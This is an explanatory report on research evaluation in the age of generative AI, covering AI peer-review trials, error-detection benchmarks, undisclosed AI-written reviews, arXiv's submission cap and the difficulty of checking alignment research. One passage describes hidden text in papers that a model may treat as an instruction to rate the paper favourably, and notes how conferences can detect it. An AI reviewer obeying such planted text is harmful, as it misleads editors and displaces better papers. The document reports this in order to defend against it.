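In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, proposes redefining a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics, and giving credit for that work. Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University offers a more precise rule in *Evaluating mathematical merit*. Guo would give no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to the rest, such as choosing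 the problem, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result.

Guo's rule would stop authors from getting credit for theorems that a chatbot could prove in an afternoon. It would be hard to apply, because committees would have to know what the tools could do when the author was working, which changes every few months. It also conflicts with rewarding exposition, because once AI can write a good survey article, a mathematician who writes one would get no credit, however many students it helped.

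Counting survey articles would not work either, since authors could mass-produce them as easily as papers. Tao's test for digestion, whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions, would be harder to cheat. A hiring committee could ask each candidate to explain an important recent proof, whether a person or an AI found it. This would take committee members' time, but they already listen to candidates' talks.

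Another possibility is to make whoever produces a result responsible for explaining it. DeMillo and Lipton argue that whoever posts a result must show that it matters, and that uploading files to GitHub places no obligation on anyone else. At an event at Caltech, participants used AI to attack open problems, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects that mathematicians then have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or recognition. OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. That would help, though a company may prefer to fund the study of its most impressive results over its most useful ones.

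Groups began issuing collective statements on the subject before the largest releases. The Leiden Declaration dates from June 2026, and *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, treats it as part of the background to OpenAI's August results. Theoretical computer scientists are now surveying their colleagues about how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change.

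Young mathematicians have the most at stake in these decisions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Ken Ono of the startup Axiom Math told a Berkeley audience in September that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Henry Bradford worries that bright people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, fears in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people are willing or able to understand them. Rewarding explanation would give newcomers useful work immediately, since there are hundreds of proofs that no one has read yet. They would still need teaching from experienced mathematicians, whom the new results have made busiest.

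## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

In a 2025 pilot, an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers for AAAI, one of the largest artificial intelligence conferences, in less than a day and for under a dollar each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). At two hours per review, people would have needed about 46,000 hours to do the same work, or 23 years of full-time work for one person.

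An AI reviewer could look for errors, advise authors before they submit, help a human reviewer write a better report, or decide which papers to accept. Researchers now have fairly good evidence on how well AI finds errors, some on its advice to authors and reviewers, and hardly any on its decisions.

### Finding errors

The usual test is to plant mistakes in real papers and count how many the AI reports. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 mistakes in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper and kept an unaltered copy. An altered copy usually had four errors: one in the mathematics, one wrong number, one misrepresented citation and one broader fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Some errors were subtle, like a flipped sign in a minor term,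 and others were blatant, like percentages that add up to more than 100. The team tested 12 AI reviewers, and a panel of three language models judged which errors each reviewer had found.

The best system in astrophysics was Skepthical, built by the same team, with 71% of the errors found. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, with 81%. Results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's score. Two small models trained specifically for this kind of work found less than 3% in either field.

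Misrepresented citations were the hardest to catch. Skepthical found 47% of them in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical's design forces it to open the cited papers. Claude Code had access to the same papers but never retrieved one, even with detailed instructions.

AI reviewers also have trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, many of them by deleting information. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and the weakest system caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. A careful referee would ask about the omission, since the authors may have left out measures that showed no effect.

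False alarms were rare except in mathematics. On the unaltered papers in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, fewer than 10% of most systems' comments were clearly wrong. But the panel and its checking software judged that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to machine learning papers. A machine learning referee would therefore have to check about three such objections to find one that might be right.

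Even correct comments take time to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. An editor who spent two minutes on each comment would need about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, nearly as long as a human review takes. Many of the comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check.

These scores may not predict how well a system finds the mistakes authors make. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, and a system that is good at spotting wrong percentages may be poor at spotting a badly designed experiment. Searching published work for real errors avoids this problem, but the total number of errors is then unknown.

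### Counterexamples in arXiv papers

Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, and colleagues tried this in mathematics, where a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) is Gehrunger's own account. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for an explicit counterexample to each. The counterexamples then went through a verification step and received a severity rating:

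| Result for the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Gehrunger thinks the fall is most likely because authors have started running an AI check before posting, as many colleagues have told him they do. If he is right, AI reviewing is already improving the literature, even though no journal organised it.

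The drop in major errors is based on very few papers. About 39 papers in the earlier group had major errors, compared with two in the later group. At the old rate, the later group would have had about eight, and a result as low as two would still come up roughly one time in 50. The true rate in the later group could plausibly be as high as 5%. The decline in counterexamples of all kinds, from 64% of papers to 39%, is much too large to be chance.

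The difference could still have other causes. Gehrunger suggests that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged AI use, so the later papers may contain errors that the model missed. They may also come from a different mix of subjects, or state their theorems more cautiously. Older papers have had more time to receive published corrections, and the model may have seen some of those in training.

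The team could distinguish between some of these explanations by comparing later papers that acknowledge AI use with those that do not, and by asking mathematicians to search a sample of the apparently clean papers for errors. A monthly count would also help, since a new habit among authors should produce a gradual decline.

A search like this can miss serious faults, because a true theorem has no counterexamples even if its proof is wrong. And unlike a formal proof, finding no counterexample doesn't show that the theorem is true.

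Similar searches have found many errors in earlier work. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used software to examine tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported substantial error rates in every field and period. Confirmed errors are useful to know about, but someone has to confirm each one and then correct the paper.

### Feedback to authors

When an AI checks a paper before submission, the author sorts the good comments from the bad ones, which spares an overloaded review system that work. The author also knows the paper better than anyone and has the strongest reason to fix it.

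The largest experiment so far found that AI feedback had a very small effect on how often authors revised their papers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, collected 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They chose about half at random and emailed their authors a link to AI feedback. Within a month, the papers in that half had 12.55% more revisions than the others. But few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this came to only one extra revision for every 200 papers.

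The comparison probably understates the effect of feedback, because it includes authors who never opened the link and the comments arrived one to five months after the paper. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than current ones. But the control group got no email, so some authors may have revised only because the message reminded them of their paper. The experiment didn't establish whether the revised papers were more accurate.

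Wang and colleagues found a clear effect among authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries and among early-career researchers, but not among more established groups. The first two groups may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments, which would make AI feedback more valuable to them.

Authors who ask for feedback just before a deadline seem to use it much more. In January 2026, Google and ICML offered authors an AI tool that commented on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report a survey with 869 responses in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said they had run new experiments because of its comments.

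These figures come from authors who volunteered to use the tool and then chose to answer a survey by the people who ran it, so they don't show that a third of all theory papers have serious gaps. But an author who spends more than an hour repairing a proof has probably found something wrong with it, and referees don't have to find gaps that authors have already closed.

### Helping a human reviewer

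The best evidence on helping reviewers comes from *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference. The researchers built a system that commented on the reviews instead of the papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged rude remarks. The researchers randomly selected about half of the trial's 44,831 reviews for feedback, which only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see.

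Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The first figure leaves out about 3,500 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already well written, so the comparison slightly overstates the difference. If none of those reviewers made changes, the rate for everyone selected was 22%, still more than twice the control group's.

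The revised reviews were also better, at least when reviewers took most of the advice. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version came first preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 such cases. Papers whose reviewers got feedback were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

The feedback did not save reviewers or authors time. Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, and authors wrote longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group. That may be worthwhile for a conference with poor reviews, but it makes a shortage of reviewers worse.

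In the AAAI pilot, each paper received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined the paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. In a separate test, it found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and reviewers, who returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. Of the answers about AI reviews, about 54% were that the review was useful and 20% that it was not. Respondents thought AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors and raising new points, but more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical mistakes. Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 47% said the AI had found a problem a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it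 had missed something a person would probably have caught.

People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Every paper got an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and cannot show whether the reviews led to better decisions. The pilot didn't replace any human reviewers, and some respondents complained that the AI reviews were so long that they created extra work.

### Deciding what to accept

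None of these trials let an AI system decide which papers to accept. AAAI told its system not to give scores or recommendations, and ICLR kept its AI feedback out of the decision.

Finding errors in a paper doesn't settle whether to accept it, because almost every paper has some. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven each, and the judges considered only three clearly false. A journal that rejected every paper that drew a plausible objection would publish almost nothing. Someone has to decide which faults matter and whether the result is interesting enough to publish despite them.

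AI reviewers seem to be worst at judging a paper's importance. The AAAI system found 76% of planted errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly.

Rivin's software also recommended a level of journal for each paper, and Rivin reports that its recommendations matched traditional assessments. That is encouraging, but agreement with human reviewers is not a very demanding standard, given how often NeurIPS's two committees disagreed. A model could also match people's verdicts by relying on the same superficial signs of quality that they use.

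Scores are also less useful if they cluster. Suppose a conference accepts 27% of its submissions, and an AI reviewer gives 10% of them an eight, 60% a seven and the rest a lower score. The conference can accept all the eights, but it then has to choose 17 of every 60 papers with a seven on some other basis. Asking the model to compare papers in pairs might spread the scores out, but it would not make the model better at judging importance.

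Generous scores from AI distort the ranking when only some papers receive them, which happens when individual reviewers use AI without disclosing it. If every paper had the same generous reviewer, the ranking would stay the same.

### How many reviews do machines already write?

About a fifth of ICLR's reviews for 2026, 15,899 in all, were entirely AI-generated, and more than half showed some AI involvement, according to *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram sells the detector used for these estimates, but in a control test the detector classified none of ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated.

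Reviewers' use of AI has probably grown quickly. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews it examined, a figure that includes much lighter use. Outside computer science, more than 30% of recent reviews at the journal Organization Science showed some AI use.

ICLR lets reviewers use AI for grammar and spelling, but a reviewer who has it write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics. ICLR also requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for the result.

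Reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews, since using it only to improve the wording would leave the scores unchanged. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI may also be more lenient to begin with, perhaps because they know less about the subject. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), an earlier study cited by Biswas and colleagues, reported that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance.

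Undisclosed use also misleads whoever makes the decision. ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and are spread randomly across papers, 61% of papers have at least one and about 20% have two or more. An area chair who sees two reviewers raise the same objection will take it more seriously, without knowing that both may have pasted the paper into the same chatbot.

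ICML tried to avoid this in 2026 by offering a choice of two policies. Policy A barred reviewers from using AI, and Policy B allowed some uses. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and the conference matched those papers with reviewers who had accepted it, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. One stated aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* is to respect authors who don't want their work fed to a language model.

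ICML requires some authors to review papers in return for submitting their own. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 of these reviewers violated the conference's LLM policy, and that ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. According to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ICML deleted all of a Policy A reviewer's reports if more than half of them looked machine-written. This left the papers that person had reviewed with fewer reviews.

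The LessWrong post argues that peer review fails when nobody can trace a judgement to a person who will answer for it. Disclosure would solve part of that problem. If an AI review is labelled, as AAAI's is, the area chair can count it once and treat it with caution.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is useful because they may catch errors the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the errors that got past the first, so only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

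Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of AI reviewers in astrophysics. With m = 20%, the formula gives these results:

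| Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 0.2 | 72 |
| 0.54 | 126 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 |

A second AI reviewer is therefore worth having, but the two together may miss two or three times as many errors as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The misses of Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions had a correlation of 0.27. About 17% of errors got past both, compared with about 11% if their misses had been independent. For wrong numbers and misrepresented citations, the correlation was about 0.04, so their misses were almost independent. An editor therefore gains most by combining systems that work in different ways.

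Adding more AI reviewers eventually stops helping. If the 11 systems that Litvak ranked had made independent mistakes, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. In fact, they all missed seven out of 100 errors. Those seven were hard for every system in the same way, so a twelfth model of the same kind would probably have missed them too.

Correlation matters even more when AI also helps write the paper. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the author runs a check that finds 80, then fixes them. A journal's AI reviewer that normally catches 80% of errors would find 16 of the remaining 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it missed exactly the same errors as the first check, it would find none, and the paper would look perfect with 20 errors still in it. This is one reason to interpret the fall in Gehrunger's error rate cautiously.

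The tests with planted errors cannot measure the size of this effect, because the errors were added in a separate editing step, not made by the AI that may have helped write the paper. A direct test would have experts find the natural errors in AI-written papers, then measure how many of those errors AI reviewers catch, using both the model that wrote the paper and models from other companies as reviewers.

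Human referees also share blind spots, particularly if they trained in the same department or belong to the same school of thought. But two referees have usually read different things and worked on different problems, while thousands of reviewers may use the same model. If that model misses a certain type of error, the error can go unnoticed at every journal that relies on it.

### Can authors fool an AI reviewer?

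Authors have always tried to please referees, but they can rarely find out in advance what a particular referee will say. With a public AI reviewer, they can test a draft as often as they like and revise it until the objections stop. Some revisions will correct the research, but others will only remove the words that prompted an objection.

Respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would write for the AI instead of for readers. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026, Science News) raises the same concern. A paper can even contain text that human readers overlook but a model may treat as an instruction to judge the paper favourably. Conferences can look for such text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what the model receives, and reject papers that contain it. Persuasive presentation is harder to police because it breaks no rule.

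Some checks are difficult to influence this way. A program that recalculates a percentage will get the same answer however confidently the author writes, and an AI system that opens a cited paper can compare it with the author's description. But a model still has to select which claims to check. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical's citation and number checks missed errors mainly because the system had never selected the claim for checking.

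This favours using AI reviewers to raise specific problems that someone can confirm, rather than to give an overall verdict. If an author hides a wrong number from the AI, the paper is no better off than it would be without AI review, but if the author inflates its overall score, it may take the place of a better paper.

### Do people defer to the AI's verdict?

Keeping a person in charge protects against these failures only if that person disagrees when the AI is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. A tired reviewer with five papers left would be tempted to accept a fluent, well-organised AI report in this way.

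The official trials found little sign that AI feedback swayed reviewers. Only 13.8% of AAAI's reviewers and senior researchers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. At ICLR, reviewers adopted less than a fifth of the system's nearly 70,000 suggestions. But people do not always know what has influenced them, and it is easier to reject a suggestion about wording than a confident claim that a proof is wrong.

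The case is clearer for reviewers who let a chatbot write the entire report, since they may never have formed a judgement of their own for it to override. Such reports may make up a fifth of ICLR's reviews, and some ICML reviewers submitted them after accepting a rule against doing so.

It probably matters whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. ICLR's system commented only after a reviewer had submitted a full review, so the reviewer had to read the paper and take a position first. At AAAI, the AI review appeared during the first phase of reviewing, alongside the human ones. Conferences could easily adopt ICLR's order, but it would rule out most of the time savings that make AI reviewers attractive.

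A conference could measure how far reviewers defer to AI reviews, which a survey can't establish. If reviewers agreed to take part in an experiment, the organisers could plant a mistake in some of the AI reviews, count how many human reviewers repeat it, and then correct the record.

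## Do limits on submissions work?

AI reviewers have so far saved people little time, so some journals, conferences and preprint servers have tried to reduce the number of submissions they receive. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month, whatever their field or record.

### arXiv's two-paper rule

The rule applies to the person who submits a paper, whose monthly quota covers all subject categories. A rejected paper counts toward the quota because moderators have already spent time on it. Papers that a co-author submits do not count, nor do papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, adds that arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead.

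Each submitter may also have only three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out. Under the new rule, this limit mostly affects people whose papers are on hold. Someone with two September papers still on hold can submit only one more in October until arXiv decides on one of them.

Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out how many papers an author with AI tools can reasonably submit. arXiv complains of thin papers, "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Gault (2026), says a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators could already slow such authors down at their own discretion, but with a fixed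 cap they don't have to argue each case.

### Did submissions fall?

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the record that Times Higher Education reported, which was 4% more than in September. That looks like a failure, but arXiv usually gets busier in the autumn. In 2024, submissions rose from 20,569 in September to roughly 24,200 in October, an increase of 18%. The same jump in 2026 would have brought about 47,500. One earlier year is thin evidence, so the cap may have kept out several thousand papers or hardly any. At least the comparison is free of one common distortion: arXiv announced the rule on the day it took effect, so authors had no chance to rush papers in beforehand.

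A cap lowers the total only if many papers come from people who exceed it. Suppose 30,000 people submit 40,000 papers in a month. Of these people, 25,000 send one paper, 4,000 send two and 1,000 send seven. A cap of two removes five papers from each person in the last group, and the total falls to 35,000. If submissions then grow by 40% a year, as they have recently, they will return to 40,000 in less than five months.

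Even that fall may only reflect delayed submissions. Someone who finishes seven papers at once can submit them over four months. Over a year, the cap blocks only papers beyond a person's 24th.

Authors can also get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. Five colleagues can send ten papers a month without breaking any rule. Other authors may combine several papers into one, which is an improvement if the papers were slices of one study but saves no reading if the result is five times as long.

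The cap does limit how much work one account can cause. 闻乐 recounts how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool called Prism to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that never took place. At that speed, one person could produce 1,600 papers a day, but could now submit only two a month. Opening more accounts has also become harder since arXiv tightened its endorsement rule.

Total submissions may be the wrong measure. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, so September's papers came to about 135 per moderator, and spending one minute on each would take just over two hours a month. Doubtful papers and support tickets take much longer. If the cap reduces those, it could help moderators a good deal even while submissions keep rising. Judging the cap would require arXiv to publish the number of tickets, the hours moderators spend and how long acceptable papers wait.

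### A cap and a fee compared

Journals can set stricter caps than a preprint server because an author they turn away can try other journals. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Its editors blame generative AI for most of the increase. Since July, an author may submit three manuscripts in a calendar year, or only two if the editors desk-reject both (JPART, 2026). Both limits are one higher in 2026 to ease the change. A manuscript counts against every listed author, so a team can't avoid the cap by taking turns submitting.

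The editors hope that authors will check their work more carefully if each submission is worth more to them. They acknowledge that the cap has drawbacks, and will review it in June 2027. The cap shows how worried a journal can become, but the editors have not yet published results that would show whether it helps.

A conference can charge for submissions instead of capping them. The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per submission, except when none of a paper's authors had another paper at the conference. It set the money aside to support reviewers. If each paper gets three two-hour reviews, $100 comes to about $17 an hour, so the fee is more useful as a deterrent than as pay. It is unclear how much the fee reduced submissions.

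Three imaginary authors show how a cap and a fee differ. Each would gain $1,000 per publication, and all their papers are already written. Amara has one strong paper with a 60% chance of acceptance. Ben has six good papers with a 40% chance each, and Carl has thirty weak ones with a 5% chance each. One conference allows two submissions per author. Another charges $100 per paper but waives the fee for authors who submit only one.

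| Author | Papers ready | Expected gain per paper | Submitted under the cap | Submitted under the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 1 strong | $600 | 1 | 1, free |
| Ben | 6 good | $400 | 2 | 6, for $600 |
| Carl | 30 weak | $50 | 2 | 1, free |
| Total | 37 | | 5 | 8 |

With no limit, reviewers would receive seven papers worth reading and 30 weak ones. With the cap, they would receive three worth reading and two weak ones, and with the fee, seven worth reading and one weak one. Neither limit stops Amara. The cap holds back Ben and Carl, but the fee stops only Carl, because he would pay $100 each time for a chance worth $50.

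The fee works so well here because the conference rarely accepts weak papers, but arXiv posts most of what it receives. If Carl's papers had a 90% chance of being posted, and a preprint were worth even $200 to him, he would pay the fee to submit all thirty.

The effect of a fee also depends on who is paying. If Carl's employer paid a $5,000 bonus per publication, each weak paper would have an expected value of $250, and he would submit them all. If Ben were a doctoral student without a grant, he might not have $600, however good his papers were. Discounts for students and poorer countries would help, but the conference would have to decide who qualifies. A cap avoids this problem because nobody can pay to exceed it.

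JPART's rule distinguishes between the two men a little better than a plain cap. Carl would probably have to stop after two desk rejections. Ben could submit a third paper if one of his first two went to referees, but his other three would have to go elsewhere or wait until the next year.

### Reviewing duties, early rejection and lotteries

Some conferences, including ICML in 2026, ask authors to review other people's papers. If each submission required three reviews of two hours each, Amara would have to spend six hours reviewing, Ben 36 and Carl 180. Carl would be working six hours for each $50 of expected gain, and would probably give up. A student can also meet this requirement as easily as a professor, provided both are competent to review.

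Many authors are not qualified to review, as ICLR found, so a duty to review would either exempt them or produce poor reviews. Unwilling reviewers may also put in little effort. If Carl pasted each paper into a chatbot and spent five minutes on the result, his 90 reviews would take less than eight hours. ICML rejected the papers of people who were required to review and broke its rules on AI. The threat of rejection gives reviewers some reason to comply, but organisers have to detect bad reviews before they can punish anyone.

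Editors can save referees' time by rejecting some papers before review, while leaving everyone free to submit. Security Studies handled its 2025 surge this way with little extra work for its associate editors, but many of those papers were obviously outside the journal's subject. Organization Science, which received more plausible papers, had to nearly double its deputy editors. An editor who sorted 90% of papers correctly would send referees about six of Amara's and Ben's seven papers and three of Carl's thirty. But the editor would have to look at all 37, and Carl could send the rejected ones to another journal the same day.

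A lottery helps when a venue has more acceptable papers than room for them. Reviewers first accept the clear successes and reject the clear failures, and the organisers draw lots among the rest. The best-known examples come from grants. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots among the small-grant applications that its assessors consider good enough. Conferences would lose less from a lottery than they might think, because luck already plays a large part in their decisions, as NeurIPS's experiments with two committees showed.

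Drawing lots saves the time that committees spend on close decisions, but referees still have to read every paper first. A lottery also rewards authors for submitting more papers. If a conference has 17 places left for 40 acceptable papers, an author with one paper in the draw has a 43% chance of a place, while an author with six has a 97% chance of at least one. A conference that used a lottery would therefore have more reason to cap submissions or charge a fee.

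### Whom do caps hold back?

Avasthi thinks arXiv's cap misses the people who cause the trouble and burdens others. Avasthi's examples include a lab with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters. The cap does the lab little harm, since a co-author can submit the third paper, but the student may have to wait until the next month. A researcher who works alone and finishes four good papers every month is worse off, because after a year half of the 48 papers would still be waiting.

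Few people have ever worked that fast, but Avasthi expects more to do so. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a researcher may move from one question to the next in days. If arXiv limits submissions to what its volunteers have time to handle, the public record will fall further behind the research each month, and the people who work fastest will reach the limit first. Some of the prolific authors Times Higher Education contacted said their output could be explained.

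Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, argues that researchers can publish less without discovering less. Cutts once used Slowly, a penpal app that delays each message according to the distance between the correspondents. The delay made Cutts think harder about each letter, and the replies were few enough to enjoy. This is more an analogy than evidence, but the point about readers is fair. Someone would need to read each of the solitary researcher's 48 papers, and posting them sooner would not create more readers.

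Counting rejected papers makes authors more cautious. Avasthi objects that they will hold back negative results and unfinished work, which preprint servers were meant to make public. arXiv does ask, in its guidance, for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared." Authors who have to choose will probably drop their weakest paper, as arXiv hopes, but they may judge weakness by what a moderator is likely to accept. They might then leave a failed experiment unpublished even if reporting it could save another lab six months.

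Dietterich says only a small share of authors cause the strain, so Avasthi would rather arXiv acted against them. One way would be to count only rejected papers towards the limit. Ben could then post all six of his papers, and Carl would have to stop after two rejections. But thin papers often pass moderation, so many of Carl's would still get through, and moderators would have to read each one. Avasthi instead proposes faster treatment for papers that come with their data, code and a record of how AI was used, with machines checking them. That may well be a better long-term answer, but arXiv introduced the cap to gain time to build such tools. In its announcement, arXiv promises to monitor and adjust the limit but doesn't say what would end it, so critics have some reason to fear that the stopgap will last.

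Which teams benefit from a limit depends on how the venue counts papers. arXiv's method favours large groups, which have many possible submitters, over people who work alone. JPART's method favours people who work alone. A professor who helps four students with one paper each exceeds its annual limit of three, even if each student did most of the work. The fourth student must then wait, publish elsewhere or leave the professor's name off the paper, which would misstate who did the research. Neither method stops a paper mill whose customers each want authorship of one paper.

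Most newcomers have only one paper to submit, so caps rarely affect them directly. They may benefit, because moderators who spend less time on prolific authors can get to a first paper sooner. But a newcomer who wants to submit several papers and has no co-authors can't share the quota with anyone, and is probably more likely to use up part of it on a paper that gets rejected. arXiv's endorsement rule is a much greater obstacle for newcomers than caps are.

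Limits can also send papers elsewhere. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was partly meant to encourage authors to find other ways to distribute them. OSF Preprints, a general server, had already stopped taking submissions in August 2025. That month, engrXiv (2025), a small engineering server, reported that submissions had grown from about 60 a month to nearly 200, and that its moderators had trouble telling real research from slop.

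That growth came more than a year before arXiv's cap, so the cap did not cause it. But it shows how few extra papers could overwhelm a small server. Moving 1% of arXiv's September submissions to engrXiv would triple its workload. If the small servers then closed too, authors could still post papers on their own websites, where no moderator would look at them.

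## How can research be judged when no automatic check exists?

Limits on submissions shorten the queue, but somebody still has to judge the papers in it. How long that takes depends on the kind of claim a paper makes. A computer can check a formal proof of any length, but people have to read, consider and dispute an argument about what it means for a machine to have goals.

### From proofs to arguments

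Roughly in order of how cheaply others can check them, research claims look like this:

| Claim | How to check it | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Formally proved theorem | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Working code | Run tests | Cases nobody tested, and the design |
| Score on a benchmark | Measure again on fresh data | Whether the benchmark measures the right thing |
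| Laboratory result | Repeat the experiment | Design and interpretation |
| Pattern in existing data | Reanalyse it, or wait for new data | Whether something else explains the pattern |
| Conceptual argument | Read it and argue about it | Nearly everything |

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), similarly distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number go up" research, people check whether a measurement has improved. "Normal science" relies on experiments or on formal methods such as mathematics. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the distant future, has neither. Carlsmith sorts research by the available checks, so relativity counts as normal science, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

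A growing volume of research does the least harm when machines can check it, because a laboratory can buy more computers. Human reviewers would have only a tenth of the time for each paper if there were ten times as many. Even unlimited time might not settle a conceptual dispute, because experts often still disagree after reading the same argument carefully.

Experimental fields also get a second chance to catch mistakes, because a false result tends to cause problems in later work that builds on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are wrong and reviewers catch half. If later work exposes 90% of the remaining 50, five errors survive. If it exposes only 10%, as might happen in a conceptual field, 45 survive. If output grows tenfold, hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, and the other rates stay the same, 80 errors survive in the experimental field and 720 in the conceptual one.

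Scientists have sometimes needed a second chance to correct a shared mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

### Why alignment research is a hard case

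Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and AI may soon produce much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

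A developer may decide to release a system based on this research. If the safety assessment is too optimistic, people may discover the mistake only after the system has done harm. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research never try to deceive anyone.

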